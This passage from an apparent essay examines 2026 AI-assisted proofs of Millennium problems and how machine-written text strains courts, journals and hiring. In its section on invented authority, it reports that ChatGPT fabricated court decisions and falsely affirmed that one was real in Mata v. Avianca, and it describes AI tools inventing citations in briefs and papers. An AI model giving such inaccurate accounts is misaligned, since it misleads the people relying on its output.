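Open problems in mathematics are a harder test, since nobody knows the answers and a proof verifier can check a proposed proof. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the best-known problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether the equations allow its speed to become infinite in a finite time, which they call a blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million each for solutions to this and six other problems.

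OpenAI's answer was that a blowup can happen. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the construction as a vortex that spirals towards a central point while stretching along its axis. The fluid's speed grows without limit, yet its total energy stays finite. Energy is proportional to the volume of moving fluid times the square of its speed. If a vortex shrinks to half its size in every direction while its speed doubles, its volume falls to an eighth and the square of its speed quadruples, so its energy halves. It can therefore keep shrinking and speeding up without needing more energy. The hard part is showing that the equations permit such a flow despite the fluid's viscosity, which tends to smooth out differences in speed.

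About 10,000 AI agents, copies of a model that could work on the Navier-Stokes problem and exchange messages, found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, the language AlphaProof uses, and verify it. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, the agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million each. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) judged that, if the proof held up, it would be by far the most important one an AI model had found.

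The result depends on an outside force that pushes the fluid, which Clay's official problem allows. Proving any one of four statements would win the prize. Two are that smooth flows last forever. OpenAI claims to have proved the other two, that smooth flows can break down when an outside force is allowed. Its proof does not settle whether they can break down without one. Three days after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and promised an unhurried review. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

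Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that outside mathematicians led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge soon found that the Lean proof did not match OpenAI's written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the computer check supports only the Lean proof, and people must check the written argument separately.

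The model's sources are also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex extensively. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying it began its own effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex, and said he got no answer.

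OpenAI later denied it. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the company's internal investigation found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, even through training. The drafts concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, so they would not have contained the finished Navier–Stokes proof, but they could have suggested a method. If the drafts had reached the model, its sources would have included unpublished work by two people already close to the answer, and its own contribution would have been smaller.

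Buckmaster and Alpöge have since made the stronger claim that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. Their 79-page paper, posted on 20 November, was also written with AI assistance. They did not release a file of numerical data that a key step depends on, so nobody outside the team could check the whole proof.

### Hundreds of manuscripts and a withheld proof

On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes result. Many came with Lean proofs. The company warned that the others could contain errors, so the 722 manuscripts are claims rather than established results. A result in the collection supports the super-strong sense of surpassing people only if the problem was really open, the Lean statement matches the problem and Lean accepts the proof. Hansen's finding about Navier–Stokes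 shows why readers should check the statement as well as the proof.

Three more claims followed on 26 October. OpenAI released the model's output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a thin needle needs to turn in every direction, and a disproof of a common assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. OpenAI held back the output for the third, which concerned Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but mathematicians had not shown that it is free of contradictions. Doing so is the first half of another Millennium problem. The second half, called the mass gap, is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles.

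OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the Yang–Mills proof. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they said on 10 November that they were satisfied, after checking that the Lean version stated the right problem. They published about a million lines of Lean code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they did not claim to understand fully.

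### The Riemann hypothesis

The most thoroughly checked result came from Alpöge and Claude on 20 November. It concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger but appear at irregular intervals. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected those irregularities to a formula now known as the zeta function. Apart from the inputs −2, −4, −6 and so on, he conjectured, every input at which this function equals zero has a real part of exactly ½. (The inputs are complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part.)

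If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of primes below *x* can never be far from the standard estimate, called li(*x*). For every *x* from 2,657 upwards, the difference is less than

√*x* · ln *x* / (8π).

There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate is 78,628. The difference is about 130, well within the limit of 550. Computers had confirmed that trillions of zeros lie where Riemann said they would, but there are infinitely many zeros, and a single exception would disprove the hypothesis.

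Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

- The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already examined it.
- Dozens of people ran the code and got the same result without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved that exact statement.
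- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Checking the statement is as important as checking the proof, because if somebody had defined the zeta function incorrectly, Lean could have certified a flawless proof of something else. To guard against a fault in Lean itself, the last check included two programs that have been formally proved, based on set theory, never to accept a false proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

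Using Lean to check a language model's work is not circular, because the two work differently. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's checker has nothing in common with a language model's statistical guesswork. It is a small conventional program that accepts a step only if fixed rules allow it, so a persuasive but invalid argument that might fool a human referee has no advantage.

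Claude's share of the proof is harder to establish. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The work took about six weeks. Lean can confirm the proof but not this account of who contributed what, and Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude. The evidence is therefore stronger that a mathematician working with a model can discover something new than that a model can do so alone.

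Neither of them has given people the explanation they wanted. Alpöge admitted in a footnote that his summary of Claude's part might make no sense. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was 98 or 99 percent certain that the proof was correct, but said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago wrote that proof and understanding have become two different things. So far, mathematicians have learned little about why the hypothesis is true.

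By December the Clay institute had not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no journal had yet published a complete account that people could read.

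| Claim | Computer check | Check by people | Missing at the latest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Lean proof | Hansen's team thinks the Lean code is probably a solution, but it does not match the paper | An agreed written proof, and Clay's review |
| Yang–Mills theory, first half | Lean proof | Five physicists confirmed that it states the right problem | The written proof |
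| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Incomplete | None outside the team | Numerical data for a key step |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean proof, accepted by several checkers | Experts vetted the statement | A readable account, and Clay's decision |

The Riemann proof is the best evidence that an AI system can surpass people in Cunningham's super-strong sense, because nobody had been able to answer the question. But Interia's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?* (2026) reports that two researchers posted a 940-page proof at the same time, after 12 years of traditional work. If mathematicians confirm that proof, people will have matched the AI system on this problem, although Claude and Alpöge took six weeks.

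These results refute the broader claim that a system which began by imitating people can only return what people already knew. They are consistent with the information argument, which leaves room for new deductions, and with LeCun's version of the source limit, since he made an exception for mathematics. The proofs do not show what imitation alone could achieve, because OpenAI and Anthropic also train their models with reinforcement learning.

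### An enzyme and two research papers

Outside mathematics, it is harder to tell what a model has contributed. On 23 September Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A research group in Copenhagen objected, saying that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

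Whatever the group told Claude counts as one of its sources. If the researchers had already identified the enzymes and suspected what they did, Claude's naming the most likely function would be useful, but much less than a discovery from scratch. To judge the claim, an outsider would need a record of what the group knew, what it told Claude and what Claude added. Laboratory experiments can confirm that an enzyme works, but not who first thought of its function. Until the two accounts agree, the case isn't evidence that AI surpasses people in any particular sense.

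Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had better control over what the agents knew. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers meant for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

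The authors knew the questions better than any other referee would, but they might also have favoured their own approach. Two papers are too few to show how often agents would fail. Still, the agents fell short of the experts they would have had to beat, which fits the difference between work that a program can mark and work that it can't. An agent can find out by itself whether its code runs, but not whether an experiment answers the question or is worth publishing.

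### Can a model invent a concept?

Somebody could accept every proof above and still say that models only work out the consequences of ideas that people gave them. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, makes this argument. Tom Zahavy is a researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on AlphaProof, and he distinguishes three kinds of reasoning:

- **Deduction** applies a rule to a case. Metals expand when heated and this rod is metal, so it will expand.
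- **Induction** finds a rule in many cases. Every metal rod we heated expanded, so metals probably expand when heated.
- **Abduction** proposes an explanation for something surprising. A door sticks on a hot afternoon, so perhaps its metal frame has expanded.

Zahavy accepts that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but he denies that they can make the leap to a new explanation, such as general relativity.

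He argues that induction could not have produced the theory because the data gave almost no reason to look for a new one. Newton's law of gravity fitted nearly every measurement. The one known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun moved 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law predicted. Mercury orbits the Sun about 415 times a century, so the error was about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, or one part in 12 million of a full circle. Astronomers had proposed an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, to explain the discrepancy. A system that learned only by reducing its prediction errors would have gained little from a new theory of space and time, and adding a planet would have been simpler.

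Deduction could not have produced the starting assumptions either, because it has to begin with them. Zahavy thinks a current model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest. It might even avoid a mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann rejected a nearly correct equation because they wrongly believed it did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak.

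The crucial assumption came from imagination. Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also pictured a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of two objects, the floor reaches both at once, just as if they had fallen. He concluded that acceleration and gravity have the same local effects, which physicists call the equivalence principle. Zahavy believes that Einstein needed bodily experience of weight and falling to reach this conclusion. He calls language models structurally incapable of taking this step, and proposes giving AI systems interactive simulations in which they could, for example, cut a lift's cable and see what happens.

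The paper supports this with history and philosophy, and reports no experiment in which a model tried to form such a hypothesis. Its history also includes a signal that did not come from measurements. Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism implied a constant speed of light, which conflicted with Newton's absolute time. Zahavy accepts that a model could notice such a contradiction, as it might notice a bug in a program, but replies that finding the error is different from thinking of the remedy. That is true, but a search could at least start from the contradiction and use it to check whether a remedy has worked.

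Zahavy's general claim that models lack abduction is also hard to reconcile with later results. He says the ARC puzzles require an abductive leap, because a few examples do not determine the unstated rule. GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. ARIA's system proposed and tested explanations for strange measurements, and some were right. Zahavy can answer that neither test involves physical sensation, but his argument then depends on whether sensation is necessary. Einstein's recollections describe how he reached the equivalence principle but do not rule out other ways of reaching it, and the thought experiment can be put into words in a short paragraph.

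Hassabis's Einstein test, as he framed it, would not settle the matter. Einstein had the idea about falling in 1907 and published the equivalence principle before 1911, so a model trained on everything up to 1911 could have the principle in its training text. The remaining work was largely a search for equations, which Zahavy already thinks a model could do. To test whether a model could make Einstein's leap, developers would have to use only text from before 1907, which would leave even less to train on.

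Recent mathematics does not settle the question either. Zahavy intends his proposal about simulations for physics, but he thinks mathematics needs creative leaps too. Early reviewers of the Riemann proof told International Business Times that a central idea was to apply methods from the Weil conjectures, a related set of problems solved decades ago, to the whole numbers. Making a method work where nobody had been able to is a considerable achievement. It will be unclear whether doing so required a new concept until somebody can explain the proof. Alpöge, moreover, chose the general approach.

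The Yang–Mills result looks more like the completion of an existing programme. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped to write the official problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. He said the mass gap has no comparable work to build on, and guessed that a solution was "pretty far off". The mass gap is a more practical test of invention than general relativity because no leaked document can contain the answer, Lean can check a proof, and Witten has said in advance that existing methods do not lead there.

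## Can machine writing damage institutions without surpassing anyone?

Most institutions have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, which accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it. A judge reading a brief or an editor reading a manuscript relies partly on signs that a competent person worked carefully on it, such as clear prose and a full set of references. A language model can reproduce those signs without knowing more than anyone else. Similarly, counterfeit banknotes need only be good enough for shopkeepers to accept.

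### Harari's argument from language

Harari makes the broadest version of this argument in his 2023 essay *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*. He points out that people created human rights, which are not written in anyone's DNA, by telling stories and writing laws, and that they created gods and money in much the same way. More than 90 percent of money is only digital information on computers, and it keeps its value because people believe what bankers and finance ministers say about it. If institutions consist of language, a machine that produces language well can affect all of them. In his talk *AI and the Future of Humanity*, Harari called language the master key to institutions "from banks to temples".

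He sets a low standard, asking what will happen once a non-human intelligence tells stories and drafts laws better than the average person. He expects AI to imitate human models at first and to produce a culture of its own only later. At Davos in 2026, according to a transcript on TubeScript, he responded to the objection that AI is only glorified autocomplete by asking whether people know where their own next word comes from. His fear for institutions doesn't depend on the answer. If an autocomplete program filled the courts with plausible briefs, judges would have the same trouble whether or not the program could think.

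Harari moves too quickly from language to control, though. Anyone can type a flawless eviction order, but no tenant has to leave unless a judge's authority stands behind it. Machine writing can do damage if officials mistake it for something a responsible person stands behind, or if there is so much of it that they cannot read it all. (Harari also fears bots that befriend voters, but that danger depends on how well machines persuade.)

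### What Hartzog and Silbey say institutions need

Hartzog and Silbey describe the damage in more detail in a paper revised in June 2026 and accepted by the *UC Law Journal*. In their account, an institution needs a purpose and a hierarchy of roles, so that somebody is accountable for each decision. It also needs experts who are free from outside pressure. It must be able to change without losing its identity, as the March of Dimes did when it turned to birth defects after the polio vaccine succeeded. Finally, people inside and outside the institution must believe in its mission and competence.

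They argue that AI undermines these conditions by eroding expertise, cutting decisions short and isolating people from one another. According to Hendrix's (2026) summary in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, they think AI usually does this damage while working exactly as intended.

In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Marcus praised Hartzog and Silbey's paper but wanted "Generative" added to its title, because he thought its criticism applied to current approaches and not to every possible AI. The paper's definition of AI, however, also includes facial recognition and automated content moderation. One of its most serious examples is a system that falsely accused 30,000 Dutch parents of welfare fraud. That system made predictions and did not imitate writing, so it is poor evidence about language models.

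Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a response to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. His main objection, in the abstract reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, is that every claim of destruction needs a baseline. He asks what baseline they are using, and suspects it is courts, universities and newspapers as they ought to work. Perlman disclosed that Claude had helped draft his response, as the law professor Paul Horwitz noted in his April 2026 Jotwell review of both papers.

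### Expertise

Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI weakens expertise whether its answers are right or wrong. Employees get less practice and pass less of their knowledge on to their successors when the answers are right, and somebody has to find and fix the mistakes when they are wrong. For instance, employees of the US Food and Drug Administration reported that an AI system called Elsa cited nonexistent studies.

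Their claim that AI is bound by existing knowledge is weaker, because the machine-assisted proofs of 2026 make it hard to maintain. But their argument about practice does not need that claim, since the better the system is, the less its users have to do for themselves.

The evidence that people lose skills by using AI is still limited. Hartzog and Silbey rely on a survey in which office workers reported making less mental effort when they used AI, and people may judge their own effort badly. A stronger study, published by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, covered four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced the system and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so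 something else may have caused the drop, and the system analysed images, not text.

Perlman's question about the baseline matters most for people who cannot afford a lawyer. For them, he says, the choice is between imperfect AI assistance and none. Markovic writes in *Equal Justice and Generative AI* that Chief Justice John Roberts has also expressed hope that AI could reduce the mismatch between the courts' resources and people's needs. Markovic expects AI to become an important source of legal help for poorer people but thinks the optimists' view is too simple.

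The effect of a chatbot on expertise depends on whose work it replaces. If a tenant with no lawyer uses one to answer an eviction notice, no lawyer loses experience, because no lawyer would have taken the case. Hartzog and Silbey's worry applies when a law firm gives the chatbot research it used to give to trainees. Neither paper measures how often chatbots replace trainees' work.

### Decisions

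The second kind of damage concerns how institutions reach decisions. Besides the judge who cannot explain her AI system's sentence, Hartzog and Silbey imagine a tax office that demands $100,000 from you because its AI system found a debt, though nobody there knows exactly how. If nobody can see the rule, you cannot argue with it and officials cannot notice that it needs changing. Hartzog and Silbey add that a machine will never refuse an order on moral grounds. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to report an apparent American missile launch, which turned out to be a false alarm.

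Hartzog and Silbey discuss one proposal for avoiding these problems. An agency would use AI only if a named person remained accountable, staff could verify that the system worked, and it did not weaken the agency's legitimacy. They accept that this might work in theory, but expect pressure to save time and money to erode the safeguards in practice.

Perlman replies that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with a standard of transparency and accountability that real institutions often fail to meet. A benefits office, for example, may already send out form letters that explain nothing. But a court can usually order the office to explain a decision, and an official can then look up which rule a colleague applied. If the office drafted its refusals with a language model and no official had formed a reason beforehand, the model could write a plausible explanation that played no part in the decision.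 The claimant would then have less to appeal against, even though the letter was better written.

### Isolation

Hartzog and Silbey's third claim is that AI replaces the contact through which colleagues learn to trust one another and handle disagreement. They cite a survey about "workslop", polished AI output that leaves someone else with more work. Among recipients, 54 percent thought the sender less creative than before, 42 percent less trustworthy and 37 percent less intelligent. In another survey, half of the school students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers.

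These figures measure what people say about AI, and the first survey concerns only bad output. Perlman's objection applies here too, since some universities fell short of being communities with a shared purpose long before ChatGPT. Horwitz, who finds the charge of isolation the hardest of the three to dispute, gives an earlier example from journalism. In 2020 *New York Times* reporters demanded a say over the opinion pages, which a separate department ran, and the publisher gave in. Horwitz wonders whether AI is speeding up damage that was already under way.

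He also thinks the two sides disagree about how to treat risk. Perlman recommends weighing the harms and benefits of each use, while Hartzog and Silbey consider the possible loss so severe and irreversible that precaution should come first. Skills and trust erode slowly, so it may take decades to gather evidence for or against their forecast. Two other effects of machine writing can already be measured.

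### Writing as a sign of effort

Many institutions screen people by their writing before examining anything else. An employer with 100 applications cannot interview everyone, so she reads the cover letters and sets aside the careless ones. This works because a good letter takes effort, and people who understand the job find it easier to write one.

Suppose a journal receives 20 good submissions and 80 weak ones. An editor reading quickly passes 90 percent of the good ones but only 20 percent of the weak ones, because most weak authors also write badly. So 18 good papers and 16 weak ones pass, and 53 percent of those are good. Then the weak authors start using a language model that makes their prose as polished as everyone else's.

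| Situation | Good papers that pass | Weak papers that pass | Good share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors write everything themselves | 18 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 53% |
| Machines polish the weak papers | 18 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 20% |
| Weak submissions also triple | 18 of 20 | 216 of 240 | about 8% |

In the second row, good papers make up 20 percent of both the submissions and the papers that pass, so the editor's reading has achieved nothing. In the third row, reviewers must examine 234 papers to find the same 18 good ones. In both cases, the machine only had to write as well as a good author, not better.

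The example leaves out a benefit. At first the editor rejected two good papers for their prose, perhaps because the authors were writing in a foreign language. If a model polished those too, all 20 good papers would pass. That barely changes the percentages, but it matters to the two authors, and a journal that banned the tools would lose their papers again.

Experimental evidence suggests that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong writers. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, then graded the results without knowing who had used it. Access to GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved quality only slightly and unevenly. Where quality improved, the least skilled students gained most. This is good for clients, but employers would find it harder to tell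 the students apart.

Newer models can produce the whole document. In June 2026 Perlman published a law review article about the future of legal scholarship that Claude Fable 5 had generated in less than an hour, according to TaxProf Blog's *Perlman* (2026). He had asked the model for a groundbreaking theory that would attract the most selective law reviews. Whatever the article's merits, an editor can no longer infer from its length and polish that somebody spent months on the question.

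### Measured effects on science

Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues tested this on scientific papers in a study published in *Science* in December 2025. They analysed about 2.1 million preprints posted to three servers between 2018 and mid-2024, and used a statistical detector to estimate when each author began writing with a language model. After that point, authors' output rose by about a third on the server for physics and computing, and by more than half on those for biology and the social sciences. It rose most among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, which suggests that the models lowered a language barrier.

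The researchers also compared the complexity of each paper's prose with whether it was later published. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication among papers that people had apparently written unaided, but with a worse chance among papers that showed signs of machine writing. This is close to what the example predicts, although the detector makes mistakes and researchers who adopted the tools may have been about to publish more anyway.

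Estimates of how much scientific writing involves a language model vary with the method. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for words, such as "delves," that had suddenly become more common. They concluded in *Science Advances* in 2025 that language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts published in 2024. The true share may be higher because authors can remove the telltale words, and the estimate does not measure the quality of the research.

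A study of papers based on NHANES, a large American health survey with public data, comes closer to measuring weak work. Tulsi Suchak and colleagues searched for papers that used a standard formula to link one factor to one disease, often ignoring other causes. They reported in *PLOS Biology* in 2025 that journals had published an average of four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 in roughly the first ten months of 2024. They suspect that AI tools and commercial paper mills contributed, but they did not show that a model wrote any particular paper. Easier access to the data may also explain part of the rise.

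Reviewers use the same tools. Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that at least 15.8 percent of the reviews for that year's ICLR, a leading AI conference, involved AI assistance. When an AI-assisted reviewer and an unassisted one gave the same paper different scores, the assisted score was higher in 53.4 percent of cases. Borderline papers with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that the company Pangram had classified 21 percent of about 75,800 reviews for the 2026 conference as entirely machine-written. Pangram sells detection software, so its figure needs independent confirmation. If it is roughly right, some authors and reviewers have been exchanging machine-written text through a process meant to obtain an expert's judgment.

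### Measured effects on job applications

In a 2025 paper, the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied cover letters on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. Before language models became common, employers were more willing to hire applicants whose letters addressed the particular job, and those applicants were more likely to complete the work. After the models arrived, tailored letters stopped predicting effort. The economists then used a model of the market to estimate what would happen if letters carried no information. Employers in the simulated market hired workers from the most able fifth 19 percent less often and workers from the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

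Those percentages come from a simulation, but Jingyi Cui and colleagues found part of the same pattern in observed behaviour. Their study, also from 2025, examined a freelancing platform that introduced a tool for drafting cover letters. Applicants who had access wrote letters that matched the job descriptions more closely, and more employers called them back. Across the platform, the correlation between a well-matched letter and a callback fell by 51 percent, and employers gave more weight to applicants' previous work. Employers adapted within months, which put good applicants with no previous work at a disadvantage.

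Better writing does not always mislead employers. In an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, Emma Wiles and colleagues gave some of them software that corrected the writing in their résumés. Employers hired those people 8 percent more often and were no less satisfied with them. Clearer writing may have helped employers understand what applicants could do. However, the software only corrected what people had written and did not make them seem interested in jobs they had never read about.

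### Invented authority

Legal citations save judges work. A judge can look up any decision a lawyer cites, but she often trusts the citation without checking, because a false one would be easy to catch and dangerous for the lawyer. Citations also follow a rigid format that lists the parties, volume, page, court and year. A model that has seen many of them can produce a new one that looks right in every detail but refers to no real decision.

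In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury from a serving cart. In 2023 his lawyers filed a brief in a New York federal court citing six decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers had got them from ChatGPT, and when he asked whether a case was real, ChatGPT replied that it was. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions. The judge ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce them, and they filed extracts that ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Perlman (2024) observed in *The Legal Ethics of Generative AI* that lawyers often mentioned the case when they warned one another about the technology.

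The warnings did not end the problem. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system made up. It passed 500 cases in November 2025, when he was finding several a day, and 1,000 by spring 2026. The people responsible include lawyers, expert witnesses and many litigants who represented themselves.

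Invented court decisions have also reached the judges who are supposed to detect them. In a 2025 insurance case in California, a retired judge supervising part of the proceedings found a brief persuasive enough to look up the decisions it cited, and discovered that some did not exist. He ordered the two law firms involved to pay about $31,000. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in Georgia, a trial judge signed an order that relied on fictitious decisions. Lawyers routinely draft orders for judges in many American courts, and the husband's lawyer appears to have drafted this one. An appeals court cancelled the order in June 2025.

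Two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew their own orders in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out serious errors. They later told the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used the AI search engine Perplexity in the other, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Such errors are more dangerous in a judge's order than in a lawyer's filing because, if nobody challenges the order, later lawyers may cite it as authority for a rule that no court ever considered.

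### What the count leaves out

We can't calculate from Charlotin's total how often machine-assisted filings contain invented authorities, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 briefs with AI assistance in one year, and 2 percent of them, or 200, cite a fictitious case. The next year the tools improve and the rate falls to 1 percent, but lawyers file 40,000 such briefs, so the number of bad ones doubles to 400. The count can therefore rise even as tools become safer and lawyers more careful. Opponents also check citations more often than they did in 2023, which raises the count, but it leaves out cases that settle before anyone checks.

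A fair comparison would also need the number of mistakes lawyers make without AI. According to Artificial Lawyer's *GenAI Hallucinations?* (2024), nobody has measured this properly, although the English regulator requires law firms to carry insurance, which implies that it expects some mistakes. Lawyers have always misread cases, but before AI they rarely made up a decision by accident.

In science, researchers can calculate how often papers cite invented sources. The detection company GPTZero checked all 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS conference and in January 2026 reported about 100 invented references in some 50 papers, or roughly 1 percent of those accepted. A false reference in a list of sixty may not affect a paper's results, but it shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers had tried to read that source.

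Artigliere, Horrigan and Jones, in *Force Multiplier?*, warn that fabricated citations are only the visible failures. They see AI as a stress test for the legal system, and think the deeper risk is that lawyers and judges differ in their ability to use it. If a model subtly misdescribes a real decision, for example, searching for the case name won't reveal the error. Someone must read the decision to catch it, and an overworked opponent may not.

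Checking a claim also takes more work than inventing one. Hartzog and Silbey cite Brandolini's law, an informal rule that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. If a machine writes a brief with 30 citations in five minutes, and a clerk needs five minutes to look up each citation, checking them all takes two and a half hours, even if every one is genuine.

### Sanctions and disclosure rules

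Courts first applied their existing rules, which make lawyers responsible for the contents of filings they sign. Holland & Knight (2025) quotes a New York State Bar report that concluded from the Avianca case that lawyers cannot rely on technology without verifying its output. Some judges also required lawyers to certify that a person had checked any machine-written language, or that every citation was accurate. A federal appeals court in New Orleans proposed a similar rule for its whole circuit but dropped it in 2024 after lawyers objected that their existing duties were enough.

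Penalties have become heavier. In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations and ordered them to show her decision to their clients. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, there would be fewer such cases to cite. Her inference has the same weakness as the database, since fines may have made most lawyers careful while the number using AI grew fast enough to offset the effect. Penalties probably have less effect on people who represent themselves, who may never have heard of the Avianca case and have no licence to lose.

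Yongyuan He and Yi Bu examined 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers in a study posted in December 2025. About 70 percent of the journals had a policy on AI, usually a requirement to disclose its use. Signs of machine writing increased as quickly in those journals as in the others. He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed AI use. Authors may fear that editors will think less of them for disclosing it, and they face little risk if they stay silent.

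A ban worked slightly better, but only briefly. The American Association for Cancer Research prohibited its reviewers from using language models in late 2023. According to Pangram's software, machine-written text in the association's reviews fell by half at first, then more than doubled in early 2024. These results count against the first regulation Harari proposed in 2023, requiring AI to disclose that it is AI. Such a rule could work for a company's chatbot, which an inspector can test, but is much harder to enforce once a person has pasted the text into a document and signed it.

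### Limits on submissions

Other institutions have limited submissions. The US National Institutes of Health found that some scientists had submitted more than 40 grant applications in a single round, and since September 2025 it has accepted no more than six a year from each lead researcher. In October 2025 the preprint server arXiv stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. The editor of the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed submissions in February 2023, when it received about 500 machine-written stories alongside some 700 from people, and reopened them the following month with new screening methods.

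A limit of this kind reduces the number of applications per person, but nobody has yet shown that it improves the quality of what gets through. The journal example suggests that a limit alone would not be enough. If it brings weak submissions back down from 240 to 80, good papers make up 20 percent of what passes, as they did before the increase. To raise that share, the editor needs new evidence of quality to replace polished writing.

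Suppose she also has authors explain their work in a short conversation, and this passes 90 percent of good authors and 20 percent of weak ones, as reading the prose once did.

| Measures | Conversations needed | Good share of what passes |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation without a limit | 234 | 27% |
| Limit without a conversation | 0 | 20% |
| Limit and conversation | 90 | 53% |

With both measures, the journal gets back to the 53 percent it started with. But it now needs 90 conversations to do what a quick reading used to do, and about two good authors fail the new test. Universities make a similar trade-off when they replace essays with oral or supervised exams, which take more of the teachers' time and cannot test whether a student can work on one question for a month.

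Invented citations are easier to deal with, because ordinary software can check that a case exists. A court that required a link to every decision cited could remove the crudest failures with almost no effort, and its clerks could spend their time checking whether the decisions support the argument.

### Adapting as institutions did to print

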